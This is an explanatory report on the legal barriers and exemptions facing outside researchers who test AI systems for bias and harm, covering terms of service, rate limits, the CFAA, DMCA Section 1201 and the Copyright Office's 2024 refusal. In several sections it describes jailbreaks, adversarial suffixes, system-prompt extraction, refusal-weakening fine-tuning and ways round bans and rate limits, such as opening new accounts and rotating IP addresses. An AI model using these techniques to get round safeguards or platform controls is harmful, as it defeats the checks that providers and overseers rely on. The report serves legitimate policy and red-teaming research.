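# Exemptions and access rules for researchers who test AI systems for bias and harm

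## What stops a researcher from testing an AI system, and what an exemption changes

Researchers outside the AI companies test AI systems for discrimination, dangerous outputs and security flaws. Laws, contracts and company controls can make such tests unlawful or impossible. Some governments and companies have therefore written exceptions for good-faith research, which means testing to find and fix flaws in a way that avoids harm. An exemption makes an otherwise unlawful act lawful for certain people or purposes. A safe harbour is a promise or legal rule that conduct meeting stated conditions will not be punished.

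A researcher might suspect that an employer's hiring chatbot ranks identical CVs differently when only the applicant's name changes. Economists have long tested employers for this kind of bias by sending them matched applications under different names. Gao, Jiang and Yan applied the method to fourteen language models in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026). They wrote pairs of profiles with the same education, employment history, age and gender, but gave one a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. They told each model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to a phone screen, using 24,024 pairs per model. The oldest model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, answered "yes" 2.12 percentage points more often for the White-coded names. Every model from 2024 or later showed either no significant gap or a gap of up to 3.01 points in favour of the Black-coded names.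 However, *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) cites work from 2024 in which language models reproduced many of the older race and gender disparities.

Gao and colleagues sent their profiles directly to the models and did not test any employer's deployed tool, where a real applicant would encounter the bias. Deployed tools are also the ones being challenged in court. In June 2026, a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, which sells screening software, must face class-action claims of discrimination. A researcher who wants to test such a tool can run into seven obstacles.

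### The barriers

The first obstacle is usually the contract. Anyone who opens an account accepts terms of service, which include a usage policy listing forbidden uses. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, found that the leading developers' terms at that time prohibited independent testing for most sensitive flaws, including by jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's refusals). A researcher who tests for bias by swapping names on a CV may break no term, but coaxing the chatbot into stating a preference for one ethnic group may well break one. The company can then sue the researcher or ban the account. Several companies had already banned researchers' accounts by early 2024.

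Rate limits, which cap the number of queries in a given period, can make a test very slow or force researchers to run one too small to detect bias. The race test by Gao and colleagues took 48,048 queries per model, which would take 96 days at an illustrative cap of 500 a day. A smaller test may miss a gap because only pairs in which the two names get different answers help to reveal it. For GPT-3.5-turbo, these were about 6% of the 24,024 pairs. Only the White-coded name got a "yes" in 953 pairs, and the reverse happened in 443, a gap of 2.12 percentage points ((953 − 443) / 24,024). Google's Gemini-2.5-flash had a gap of 0.37 points, which was barely significant (p = 0.041) even with all the pairs. With a tenth of the queries, a gap of that size would most likely not be statistically significant. *Ex Parte Meeting Concerning Class 4* (2024), by the Hacking Policy Council and Joint Academic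 Researchers, cites a jailbreaking study whose team ran only a small experiment because of rate limits and the risk of suspension.

Computer-crime law is another obstacle. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows prosecutions and private lawsuits against people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed their authorisation. How it applies to hostile prompts is unsettled, but a tester who continues under a new account after a ban seems to face more legal risk than one who was never banned.

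Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act generally makes it unlawful to circumvent a technological measure that controls access to a copyrighted work (Federal Register, 2024). Software is such a work, so a researcher who breaks the encryption on a hiring program to read its ranking rules risks violating the law. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's account of the Copyright Office's position, a jailbreak prompt alone probably does not count as circumvention.

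Data-protection law does not restrict researchers who test a hiring tool with invented CVs. But to check whether the tool treated real past applicants of different ethnic origins differently, researchers need the applicants' files and data on their ethnic origin. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation prohibits processing data on ethnic origin unless one of a short list of justifications applies.

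Some material is illegal to make or hold, whatever the motive. This is a barrier to testing whether an image generator will produce sexual images of children, but not to testing how a system handles CVs. Longpre and colleagues note that knowingly prompting a model for certain content can be a crime in some jurisdictions, even when the purpose is to test the model.

The last barrier is lack of access to the deployed system. The chatbot may be open only to applicants for a real vacancy, and only the recruiter may see its rankings. Testing the underlying model is a poor substitute. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, built a complete screening system, with job requirements, screening rules and permissions, and ran 210 CVs through it on four models. They found little or no bias based on names. They also found that the form of the question mattered, because when the system compared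 two CVs side by side, their order significantly changed which one the model picked. An outsider who does not know how the employer configured its tool cannot tell whether a result from the underlying model also holds for that tool.

### What one waiver leaves in place

No single body can remove all seven barriers. A company can waive its own terms but not the criminal law, and it can still close the accounts of researchers whom a legislature has exempted from a statute. Research that qualifies for the US copyright exemption for security research may still incur liability under other laws, including the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which the exemption names. *DOJ's New CFAA Policy*, by Ferber, McClelland and colleagues, describes a US Justice Department policy that directs prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under that Act. The policy does not stop a company from bringing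 a private lawsuit.

Longpre and colleagues ask companies for two commitments: a legal safe harbour, which is a promise not to sue, and a technical safe harbour, which is a promise not to suspend or restrict the researcher's account. With only the legal promise, a researcher could still be locked out. The US Copyright Office drew a similar distinction in 2024, when it refused a petition to exempt AI bias research from Section 1201, the anti-hacking provision of the DMCA. According to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*, the Register of Copyrights traced the researchers' difficulties to companies' control of their platforms, not to Section 1201.

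An exemption makes testing lawful, but it does not oblige the developer to provide access by opening an account, raising a rate limit or handing over a ranking. Permission is nearly enough for a model whose weights anyone can download, because the researcher can run it on a private machine without an account that could be closed. For a chatbot on a vendor's servers, permission may help very little unless another rule makes the vendor cooperate.

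### Bias testing, red-teaming and security research

Bias testing measures whether a system treats groups of people differently without justification. Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail or cause harm. The term comes from computer security, where a red team is authorised to imitate an attacker. Security research looks for weaknesses that would let someone break into a system, take data from it or control it. The three overlap, since a jailbreak can be used for any of them, but the law mostly recognises security research.

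The copyright exemption defines good-faith security research as testing, investigating or correcting "a security flaw or vulnerability". A hiring tool can mark down certain names without having such a flaw, because the software may be running exactly as its makers configured it. In an April 2024 letter quoted by the Hacking Policy Council and Joint Academic Researchers, the Justice Department acknowledged that the exemption may not be broad enough for research that falls outside "security" concerns, and asked the Copyright Office to consider covering research into bias and other harmful outputs. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, which argues for wider protection, says companies' policies for reporting vulnerabilities also generally exclude non-security problems and algorithmic flaws.

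### Levels of access

At the lowest level of access, the tester sends queries and reads the outputs, as any customer does. This is enough for the CV test but works less well for dangerous capabilities, because when a model refuses, the tester cannot tell whether it is unable to answer or its safeguards (the refusals, filters and monitoring that a developer adds to prevent misuse) blocked the answer. To remove the safeguards, the developer either switches off the filters or supplies a version of the model never trained to refuse. The tester can then see what the model can do once somebody has defeated its safeguards.

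Access to internal signals lets a tester see more, including the probability that the model assigned to each possible next word and the activity of its artificial neurons. Even the CV tester would benefit. A "yes" or "no" shows a difference only when the answer flips, but the probability of "yes" could show a small shift in almost any pair of CVs, so the tester should need far fewer queries. At the highest level of access, the tester works with the weights, which are the numbers set during training that make up the model, and can retrain the model or trace how it arrives at an answer.

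Each step also gives testers more that could leak. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that word probabilities can reveal a model's size and architecture, and that a malicious tester could use a version without refusals to plan a cyberattack. They think developers can contain most of these risks, for instance by keeping the weights on their own servers and giving testers access through a controlled interface.

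Technical writing often calls these levels of access black-box, grey-box and white-box, but papers define "grey-box" differently. Charnock and colleagues use it for limited access to a model's internal signals. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses it for access to logs, prompts and records of what an AI agent did, without any view inside the model. Outside researchers can often only query a model, while the developer's own staff may see everything, according to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026). Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues note in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that when developers share more, they typically do so through private contracts whose terms the public rarely sees.

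### Six questions that fix the scope

The scope of an exemption is what it covers. Six questions settle it, and they apply equally to statutes, company promises and access schemes.

1. *Who* may test? The answer can be anyone who behaves properly, or only university staff, approved organisations or contractors of the developer.
2. *Which systems* may they test? A rule may reach every AI system, only products already on sale, or only machines that the researcher owns.
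3. *Which purposes* count? Security alone is the common answer. Bias, safety and copyright infringement are candidates for a wider one.
4. *Which acts* become lawful? Sending a jailbreak prompt, opening a second account, breaking encryption, storing what comes out and publishing it are separate acts, and a rule can allow some without the others.
5. *How much* may they do? Limits can fall on queries, people, days or records, and drafters disagree on whether one cap should bind everyone or each project should get its own.
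6. *On what conditions?* Typical ones are avoiding harm to users, reporting flaws to the developer before publication (often 90 days before) and deleting other people's data. Advance approval, a check on the project before it starts, is a heavier condition than later review of what the researcher did.

The copyright exemption for security research has kept its name while its terms have changed. TLPC's *Section 1201 Security Research Exemption* describes the 2015 version, which covered only consumer devices, motor vehicles and certain medical implants, required a "controlled" environment, and excluded research that broke any other law. The computer scientists Felten and Halderman later asked the Copyright Office to remove each of these limits, along with the word "solely" before the permitted purpose. The 2024 text drops the device list and the word "controlled" but keeps "solely". Researchers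 who break another law no longer lose the exemption, though they are still liable under that law.

The CV tester would fail two of the questions under the 2024 text. The purpose does not qualify, because bias is not a security flaw. The system probably does not qualify either, because the exemption covers a machine that the researcher has lawfully acquired, or one whose owner or operator has authorised the work, and the chatbot runs on somebody else's computers.

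### Broad or narrow

The case for a broad exemption is that nobody knows in advance where a system will fail, so nobody can list the people or methods that will find the failure. Longpre and colleagues argue that developers' own teams are too small and too alike to represent all their users, and that these teams have an interest in the result. Company access programmes tend to favour people with connections. Legal threats mostly deter honest researchers, since someone intent on misuse will ignore the terms, and researchers who fear a ban tend to study milder problems instead of the ones that matter. On this view, an exemption should cover anyone who meets set conditions on conduct, with compliance judged afterwards. Malicious users would gain nothing, because they would lose protection as soon as anyone examined what they had done.

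One argument for a narrow exemption is that later review cannot undo some harms. If a tester extracts a working attack from a model, a court that finds bad faith a year later cannot take it back. Developers also cannot easily tell researchers from attackers, because both may send the same prompts. Longpre and colleagues accept that separating them cheaply is the hard part of a technical safe harbour. Testing can also put other people at risk, including those whose records the tester holds. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend "targeted" safe harbours, which would protect only auditors who follow established best practice and would avoid leaving a gap in liability. The strength of this argument depends on the test. A test with invented CVs is unlikely to do worse than embarrass a vendor, while a model stripped of its safeguards could help someone carry out a cyberattack. A rule written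 only to prevent the cyberattack will also stop the CV test.

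## The US Copyright Office's refusal to exempt AI bias research

The copyright exemption for security research, which the CV tester cannot use, is one of more than two dozen that the US Copyright Office reviews every three years. In 2023 Jonathan Weiss petitioned the Office to add one for research into bias in generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. The Office rejected the petition in October 2024, mainly because it found that researchers who jailbreak a chatbot, or open a new account after a ban, are probably not violating Section 1201, so an exemption would not help them.

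### Section 1201 and the three-year review

Congress passed the Digital Millennium Copyright Act in 1998, when it feared that people would copy and distribute digital works on a vast scale. Section 1201 of the Act protects the digital locks that copyright owners put on their works, such as the encryption on a DVD.

The AI case depended on what Section 1201's ban means by "circumvent" and by a lock that "effectively controls access" to a work. To circumvent a lock is to descramble or decrypt a protected work, or "otherwise to avoid, bypass, remove, deactivate, or impair" the lock, without the copyright owner's authority. A lock effectively controls access if, in its ordinary operation, a person must apply information, a process or a treatment, with the owner's authority, to reach the work. A password prompt fits this definition because the user has to supply information to get in, and a hacker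 who enters through a back door circumvents it.

The ban can also apply to people with lawful reasons for getting past a lock, such as a film teacher who needs a clip from a DVD. Congress therefore wrote some permanent exemptions into the statute and set up a procedure for adding temporary ones. Every three years the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office, takes petitions and evidence and consults the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA, part of the Commerce Department). The Register then makes a recommendation to the Librarian of Congress, who issues the rule. The first review, in 2000, produced two exemptions.

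According to the final rule in the Federal Register (2024), a petitioner's evidence must show that, in the next three years, the ban is more likely than not to harm people's ability to make noninfringing uses of a particular class of works. The petitioner must show that the class includes works protected by copyright, that the use does not infringe that copyright, that users are being harmed or are likely to be, and that Section 1201 is the cause of the harm.

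The Register then weighs five factors: the availability of copyrighted works, their availability for nonprofit archives and education, the circumvention ban's effect on research and criticism, the effect of circumvention on the market for the works, and anything else the Librarian considers appropriate. The usefulness of the research counts for little unless the petitioner can show that Section 1201 hinders it.

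### From "bias" to "trustworthiness"

Weiss's short petition asked for access to "generative AI models" for "the purpose of researching biases", with measures to prevent misuse. In October 2023, the Office sorted that year's petitions into seven classes, and his became Class 4. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Section 1201 NPRM Includes Petitions for New Exemptions* (2023) described it as a request to allow security research into inherent bias.

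His supporters soon asked for a broader exemption. The Hacking Policy Council, which campaigns for legal protection of security research, drafted wording that covered research on "alignment", meaning whether an AI system behaves as people intend. A group of academics, several of whom had also written the safe-harbour proposal by Longpre and colleagues, preferred "trustworthiness" because it was a broader and more common term, and the Council adopted it. The supporters used the term to cover discrimination, sexual content, impersonation of real people and other harmful outputs.

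The supporters argued that the existing security exemption might not cover this work. The Council gave the examples of a tester who manipulates a system into racial discrimination and one who gets it to produce synthetic child abuse material. Neither is necessarily looking for a way to break into a computer.

The Justice Department's computer-crime section and Senator Mark Warner each wrote a letter supporting the general aim of the exemption. The Justice Department section wanted the protection to cover more than generative AI. Both stressed the value of research into the safety and trustworthiness of AI systems, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), the Register's formal recommendation.

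### The opponents' case

Three groups filed objections. ACT | The App Association is a trade group for software developers. DVD CCA and AACS LA, which filed jointly, are the bodies behind the copy protection on DVDs and Blu-ray discs. Joint Creators represented copyright owners.

Opponents of the exemption argued that the class was too broad. ACT warned of damage to "all software markets". The disc-protection bodies pointed out that manufacturers were building AI into televisions and Blu-ray players, so an exemption for AI systems could also allow people to break the digital locks on films. At the hearing on 17 April 2024, Steven Englund, speaking for Joint Creators, said the wording covered "any computer under the sun".

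They also argued that the record was thin. Joint Creators pointed out that the supporters had not named the technical measures they wanted to bypass or explained how they would bypass them. In the opponents' view, the researchers' obstacle was the companies' terms of use, and the Copyright Office cannot release anyone from a contract. They added that Congress and the agencies were still working on AI policy and that a copyright rulemaking was the wrong place to set that policy first.

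The supporters replied with a list of barriers (account requirements, rate limits and the safeguards that block certain prompts or outputs) and ways around each. But some of their answers made the class look wider. In the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Public Hearing Class 4* (2024), panellist Shayne Longpre, then a doctoral student at MIT, called the line between generative and other AI "a little bit artificial". That is a reasonable view of the technology, but the proceeding requires evidence for each part of a class, so the supporters also had to show harm to research on non-generative systems.

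### How the Register cut the class down

Shira Perlmutter, then the Register, first narrowed the class to match the evidence. She left out non-generative AI systems because nobody had given a specific example of Section 1201 hindering research on one. She left out televisions, phones and other devices for a similar reason. The cited studies dealt mostly with services such as ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney, which run on the provider's servers. Studies of models with downloadable weights showed no sign that researchers had been obstructed. Longpre and colleagues had themselves observed that researchers concentrate on such models because they can use them without the risk of having an account closed.

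The Register did accept the proposed exemption's broad purpose. One study in the record had tried jailbreak prompts on forbidden topics ranging from political lobbying to health advice, and its methods did not vary meaningfully with the topic. Because researchers testing for bias and those testing for other problems used much the same techniques, she found enough in common to treat "trustworthiness research" as one category.

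The remaining class covered research, done without the provider's permission, on the component programs of generative AI systems offered over the internet. It would include research on a hiring chatbot built on a language model, but not on an older program that scores CVs without generating text. The Register made no finding about whether Section 1201 obstructs tests of such older programs.

Perlmutter reasoned that a chatbot usually consists of several programs, including the interface, the filters and the software that tracks usage, and that copyright probably protects at least some of them. She found it unclear whether copyright protects the model itself, or whether a customer who types a prompt gains access to the model in the legal sense. She left these questions open because the case did not depend on them.

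The petition failed on causation, not on infringement. The Register of Copyrights concluded that if a copyright owner could make out a claim at all, all four factors that courts use to decide fair use would favour the researchers. They copied little, their purpose was different from that of the software, and their papers did not compete with it.

### Why most testing is not circumvention

Perlmutter examined the three kinds of barrier that the supporters had named, starting with accounts. She agreed that a login system is clearly an access control, and that a researcher who hacked one could violate Section 1201. But the supporters described people who opened a second account with a different credit card and phone number, or borrowed a colleague's account. These researchers enter valid credentials, so the login system works as designed. Most district courts that have considered this do not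 regard it as circumvention. In a 2004 New York case, a company had entered a competitor's web service with a password that the competitor had issued to someone else. The court found that the company had not bypassed the password system in its "gatekeeping capacity".

Rate limits did not fit the definition of an access control because they don't require the user to supply anything, only to refrain from sending too many queries. The supporters had named "backoff", in which a program waits longer after each refusal before trying again, but this keeps the researcher within the limit, and OpenAI's own documentation explains how to do it. They had also named rotating IP addresses, the numbers that identify computers on a network, so that queries seem to come from different places. Perlmutter found the evidence on rotation thin. She relied on a 2016 Indiana case in which the court rejected a Section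 1201 claim over blocks on traffic from certain providers, because the defendants could still reach the site through others.

The Register gave safeguards the most analysis and sorted them into three groups. External filters are separate programs that check the user's prompt or the model's answer. System prompts are hidden instructions that the provider adds to the user's text. Alignment training adjusts the model so that it is less likely to produce objectionable material. In the Register's view, none of these requires a user to apply information to gain access, because the user already has access and an almost unlimited variety of prompts will get an answer.

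She noted that the filters are also statistical. In one cited study, OpenAI's filters missed 60% of phishing-related content even when nobody was trying to evade them. In another test of 200 sample requests, a filter blocked 97–99% of harmful requests and 2–5% of helpful ones. It is hard to say which prompts such a system keeps out.

Even if safeguards were access controls, Register Perlmutter doubted that a jailbreak prompt would circumvent them. A tester who hides a question about malware inside a role-play sends text through the same channel as any other user, and the system processes it in the same way. The closest case to traditional circumvention was the adversarial suffix, a string of seemingly random characters added to a prompt to make the model answer instead of refusing. Perlmutter thought this might impair the model's training no more than a cleverly worded prompt does. She took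 a similar view of fine-tuning, which means training a model further on new data. Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals, but one study had found that even harmless fine-tuning does so by accident, which suggests that refusals are a weak access control.

### The evidence that researchers were deterred

The supporters could still have won part of the argument by showing that fear of Section 1201 had stopped lawful research, but the Register found no such case among their examples.

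The best-known example involved Midjourney, which banned Reid Southen when he and Gary Marcus tested whether the service would reproduce copyrighted images. Southen opened two more accounts, lost those as well, and completed the project. Midjourney also added a threat of legal action to its terms, but it was general and did not mention Section 1201. The other main example was the jailbreaking study whose team limited its experiment on Ernie, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu, because of rate limits and the risk of suspension. The team did not say that it had considered bypassing those limits but held back for legal reasons. It also tested chatbots from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google without reporting any trouble.

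Boucher, a trust and safety researcher, gave a similar account in a statement for the Hacking Policy Council's submission. He wrote that a service had banned him for testing of this kind. His experience supports the case for protecting researchers, but the company stopped him by closing his account, and an exemption from Section 1201 would not have reopened it.

The Register wanted at least one concrete case of research abandoned because of the statute, especially as she doubted that a claim against the researchers would succeed. She did not require lawsuits or threatening letters. This standard is hard to meet, since a researcher who drops a project on a lawyer's advice rarely publishes anything about it. But the supporters had several months in which they could have collected signed accounts of abandoned projects. Their filings also weakened the argument that the statute deterred research,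 because the academics had written that the risk of losing an account "by itself may dissuade researchers".

Perlmutter's last argument was that exempting jailbreaking for trustworthiness research would imply that jailbreaking for other purposes violates Section 1201. Researchers and ordinary users outside the exemption could then be worse off than before. Her argument holds only if she was right about the law. If courts instead treated jailbreak prompts as circumvention, the trustworthiness researchers would be the people who most needed the exemption.

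### Where the Commerce Department disagreed

NTIA supported an exemption. It agreed with the Register that new accounts, IP rotation and backoff fall outside Section 1201, but it disagreed about using jailbreak prompts to extract a system prompt. Providers often train their models not to reveal the system prompt, and NTIA argued that a researcher who extracts it with a jailbreak has circumvented a technological measure.

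Extracting a system prompt is a stronger example than the ordinary jailbreak because the researcher obtains a specific hidden text, which copyright may protect. It also matters for bias testing, since a hiring chatbot's hidden instructions may contain the screening rules that disadvantage some applicants. The Register replied that jailbreak prompting "as described in the record" is unlikely to involve circumvention, so a researcher who extracts a system prompt has less reassurance than one who only asks the chatbot to rank CVs.

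NTIA also gave more weight than the Register did to the academics' statements that Section 1201 deterred them, which the Register considered too vague to rely on. NTIA believed that contract terms do not remove the problem, because breaking a user agreement may carry a lighter penalty than violating Section 1201.

### The security exemption and the AI wording compared

The supporters had modelled their text on the exemption for good-faith security research, and the similarity caused them a problem. The table compares both texts with Weiss's original request and the class the Register analysed.

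| Condition | Security exemption (2024) | Weiss's petition | Hacking Policy Council's wording | Class the Register analysed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programs | Any computer program | Generative AI models | Programs on a machine or network "on which an AI system operates" | Components of generative AI systems offered over the internet |
| Machine and permission | Lawfully acquired, or used with the owner's or operator's authorisation | No limit | Same as the security exemption | The provider's servers, without permission |
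| Purpose | Solely good-faith security research | Research into biases | Good-faith trustworthiness research | Good-faith trustworthiness research |

The Council's wording on programs is narrower than the security exemption in requiring an AI system to be running on the machine, but looser in that it would then cover every program there, even those unrelated to AI. The Register rejected the wording because it would cover those unrelated programs.

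The condition on machines was the biggest problem. Requiring a lawfully acquired device works for security researchers, who can buy a car or a router and take it apart at home. Chatbot testers have no device to acquire, so they could qualify only with the operator's permission, and a researcher who has that permission does not need an exemption. The text would therefore have excluded the people it was meant to protect. NTIA noticed this and proposed dropping the condition.

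Perlmutter did not have to rule on that version, but she wrote that she would have "significant reservations" about it. Earlier exemptions were for people who had lawfully obtained a copy or a device, while this one would mainly cover activity on servers that the researcher has no legal right to use. She would also have to consider abuse and the provider's costs, since heavy use of a large model is expensive and could affect free or cheap services for the public. Any future petition will have to answer this objection, perhaps by proposing a limit on the number of queries.

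The two texts differ most in the purposes they allow. The security exemption is limited to security flaws, and researchers must use what they learn mainly to promote security or safety. They must also work in an environment designed to avoid harm. NTIA asked the Register to read the security exemption broadly if she refused a new one. It argued that a biased output could count as a security flaw because correcting the bias would improve the system's security or safety.

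The Register declined, reasoning that nobody had petitioned to expand the security exemption, that it and the proposed exemption cover different uses, and that its condition on machines would still exclude most of the research. The last point is sound for chatbots but not for a hiring program that a researcher buys and installs. Encryption on such a program is a real access control, and a generous reading of the security exemption would have allowed a bias tester to break it. Without that reading, the tester risks violating Section 1201, while a security researcher may lawfully decrypt the same program.

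### What the refusal settled

The Librarian adopted the Recommendation in full, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024), and the rule took effect on 28 October 2024. Suzy Wilson, the Office's general counsel, stressed that the Office was taking no position on the research itself and said the matter "simply is not within the scope of 1201", according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024). The Office suggested in the Recommendation that Congress may wish to act and that other agencies may have the authority to help.

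Several supporters treated the loss as a partial win. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* called the Office's reasoning "actually good news", and HackerOne's *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers* expressed a similar view. HackerOne, which runs programmes for outsiders to report flaws to companies, had filed comments in favour of the exemption. Security Magazine quoted a representative of Bugcrowd, a company in the same business, who thought good-faith researchers could now use the named techniques "without fear of reprisal under DMCA".

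A researcher who receives a threatening letter about jailbreak prompts can point to the Recommendation, a public, reasoned statement by the agency that administers the exemptions. But it does not bind a court that hears a company's lawsuit. The Register also limited most of her findings to the evidence before her, with phrases such as "unlikely" and "on this record", so a company with better evidence about how its safeguards work could argue that they do control access to a copyrighted work.

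Breaking into an account system or decrypting a locally installed program has no such support, because it probably circumvents an access control. The Register reached no conclusion about AI built into devices. The decision did not change researchers' position outside copyright law. The CV tester who worries about a ban gained only some confidence that opening a second account would not add a Section 1201 claim to the company's other complaints.

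### The 2026–27 proceeding

The Register invited AI researchers to try again if they could show that Section 1201 was obstructing them. The next opportunity came when the Office opened its tenth proceeding on 9 June 2026. Petitions to create or renew exemptions were due on 24 August.

The security exemption seems likely to be renewed. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions* (2026) lists it among the exemptions that somebody has asked to keep. Blaze and Bellovin (2026) requested its renewal in *Petition to Renew a Current Exemption Under 17 U.S.C. § 1201*, as did Specter (2026) on the same form. The streamlined renewal procedure keeps the text unchanged, so it cannot add bias research to the permitted purposes. Anyone who wants different wording has to petition for a new exemption and prove the case from the start.

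On 28 October 2026 the Office published its notice of proposed rulemaking. It had reviewed forty-three renewal petitions, and the Register intends to recommend readopting every existing exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, which met substantial opposition and now has to go through the full procedure. The Office grouped that exemption and the petitions for new or expanded exemptions into ten classes.

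The U.S. Copyright Office's public guide to the proceeding, *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026), does not make clear whether any of the ten classes covers AI research. It names only Class 8, on repair, and leaves the other nine to the notice. The deadlines are 7 December 2026 for supporters' evidence, 22 February 2027 for opponents and 22 March for replies. The renewed exemptions will run from October 2027 to October 2030. If none of the ten classes concerns AI, researchers will have to wait for the eleventh proceeding to ask again.

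## Computer-crime law in the United States and Britain

A researcher who opens a false account to test a hiring site probably does not violate Section 1201, but may still commit a computer crime. Both the United States and Britain make it an offence to access a computer without authorisation, and neither country's statute exempts research. In the United States, judges have narrowed the offence, and the Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, with no limit on how many people can do it. The British government plans to keep its offence but add a defence. According to reports, the defence would protect about 300 accredited people doing one kind of testing.

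### Unauthorised access in the American statute

Congress passed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in 1986. The provision that matters most to researchers applies to anyone who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization or exceeds authorized access" and so obtains information. It covers almost any computer connected to the internet. A first offence usually carries up to a year in prison, or up to five years if, for instance, the offender acted for financial gain. A company can also sue under the Act, generally if it can show losses of at least $5,000 within a year.

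Congress did not define "without authorization" in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. It defined exceeding authorised access as using permitted access to obtain or alter information that the person "is not entitled so to obtain or alter", which leaves unclear what can remove that entitlement. If a website's terms of service can, a user who gives a false name on a site that requires real names commits a federal crime. If only a technical barrier such as a password can, the false name is at most a breach of contract. The answer matters to bias testers because the matched applicants they use are generally invented.

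### Fictitious job seekers in court

Four academics and the publisher of *The Intercept*, represented by the American Civil Liberties Union, took this question to court in 2016. By 2020 the case was called Sandvig v. Barr and concerned the plans of two of the academics, Christo Wilson and Alan Mislove, computer scientists at Northeastern University. They wanted to register fictitious job seekers on hiring sites, post fictitious vacancies and see whether the sites ranked equally qualified candidates differently by race or sex.

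The sites' terms prohibited false information. Nobody had threatened the two men with prosecution, but the government had not ruled it out. They argued that the risk of prosecution violated their First Amendment right to free speech.

Judge John Bates, of the federal district court in Washington, wrote in 2018 that creating the false accounts would violate the Act, but in March 2020 he decided that it would not. He held that a person accesses a computer without authorisation only by getting past a gate that checks whether the user has a right to the information, such as the password on a private account. A sign-up page where anyone can choose a username and password is not such a gate, even if the site's terms require users to give true details.

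Bates was also concerned that treating breaches of website terms as crimes would give people poor warning of what is criminal, since the terms are long, change often and are read by few people. It would also let private companies decide what counts as a federal crime each time they rewrote their terms. When a criminal statute is ambiguous, American courts lean towards the reading that favours the defendant, and they avoid readings that raise constitutional problems. Because he found no crime, Bates dismissed the case as moot and did not rule on the First Amendment claim.

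The dismissal gave the academics most of what they wanted, but it came from a trial court, whose decisions do not bind other judges. The hiring sites were not parties to the case and could still sue over a breach of their terms.

### The police sergeant and the open footnote

The Supreme Court interpreted the same statute a year later, in a case unrelated to research. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had looked up a licence plate in return for money, using a database he was allowed to use only for police work. In June 2021 the Court overturned his conviction by six votes to three. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote that people exceed authorised access when they enter parts of a computer, such as files, folders or databases, that are off limits to them. Someone who is allowed to open a file does not commit this offence by opening it for a bad reason. She pointed out that the government's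 reading could make it a crime to embellish an online-dating profile.

Van Buren helps bias testers because it makes the user's purpose irrelevant to whether access is authorised. A hiring site that lets the public see a page cannot easily argue that viewing it for research is a crime. But in a footnote the Court declined to decide whether limits on access must be technical or can also come from contracts and policies. Judge Bates had decided that question in the researchers' favour, but a company can still argue the opposite in another court.

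The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, leaned towards the technical reading in 2022. In a dispute between LinkedIn and hiQ, a company that collected data from LinkedIn profiles, it found that "access without authorisation" probably does not apply to web pages open to everyone. In Facebook v. Power Ventures (2016), the same court had held that breaking terms of use does not by itself violate the Act, but that Power Ventures had violated it by carrying on after Facebook sent it a cease-and-desist letter. A researcher who keeps testing after receiving such a letter is closer to the position of Power Ventures than to that of Wilson and Mislove.

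### The 2022 charging policy

In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors to decline cases against people doing good-faith security research, which it defined in nearly the same words as the copyright exemption. Researchers need no licence, employer or particular nationality to qualify. Prosecutors judge their conduct afterwards, and people who look for flaws in order to extort the owner cannot protect themselves by calling it research.

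Years of talks between officials and the hacking community led to the policy, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a weekly bulletin from disclose.io, which promotes safe-harbour terms for security researchers. The bulletin quotes Leonard Bailey, who leads the Department's cybersecurity unit and helped bring about the change, as saying that the Department "has never been interested" in prosecuting good-faith research.

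The definition leaves out bias testing, as the Department acknowledged in its 2024 letter to the Copyright Office. However, the 2022 announcement also said that creating fictional accounts on hiring, housing or rental websites should not by itself lead to federal charges. Wilson and Mislove's plan matches that description almost exactly. A bias tester who invents job seekers therefore has the Department's assurance, although not as a researcher. A tester who breaks through a login to read a ranking has no such assurance, because the purpose is not to find a security flaw.

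### Who is still exposed

The policy binds prosecutors but not courts, as *Policy Pulse* notes, and a later administration could withdraw it without Congress. It also does not prevent private lawsuits, which are probably the larger risk for academics. hiQ had persuaded the appeals court on the computer-crime question, but in November 2022 a trial judge found that it had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, partly because its contract workers had used false identities on the site. A university team running an audit would do less commercial damage than hiQ but would breach the same kind of term.

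Researchers also face risk under state law, because the states have their own computer-crime statutes and the federal policy does not bind state prosecutors. California's statute lets the owner of a computer sue as well. In *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026), Disclose.io examined ten AI bills from seven states; four of the bills were already law. None of the ten makes researchers liable for anything or gives them a safe harbour.

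Disclose.io infers an indirect effect, that developers required to document how they reduce the risk of cyberattacks will have one more reason to refuse a tester's ambiguous request. Connecticut's law is the most helpful of the ten because it defines a cyberattack as access without authorisation, so the risk that developers must plan for does not include authorised tests.

### When an AI agent does the testing

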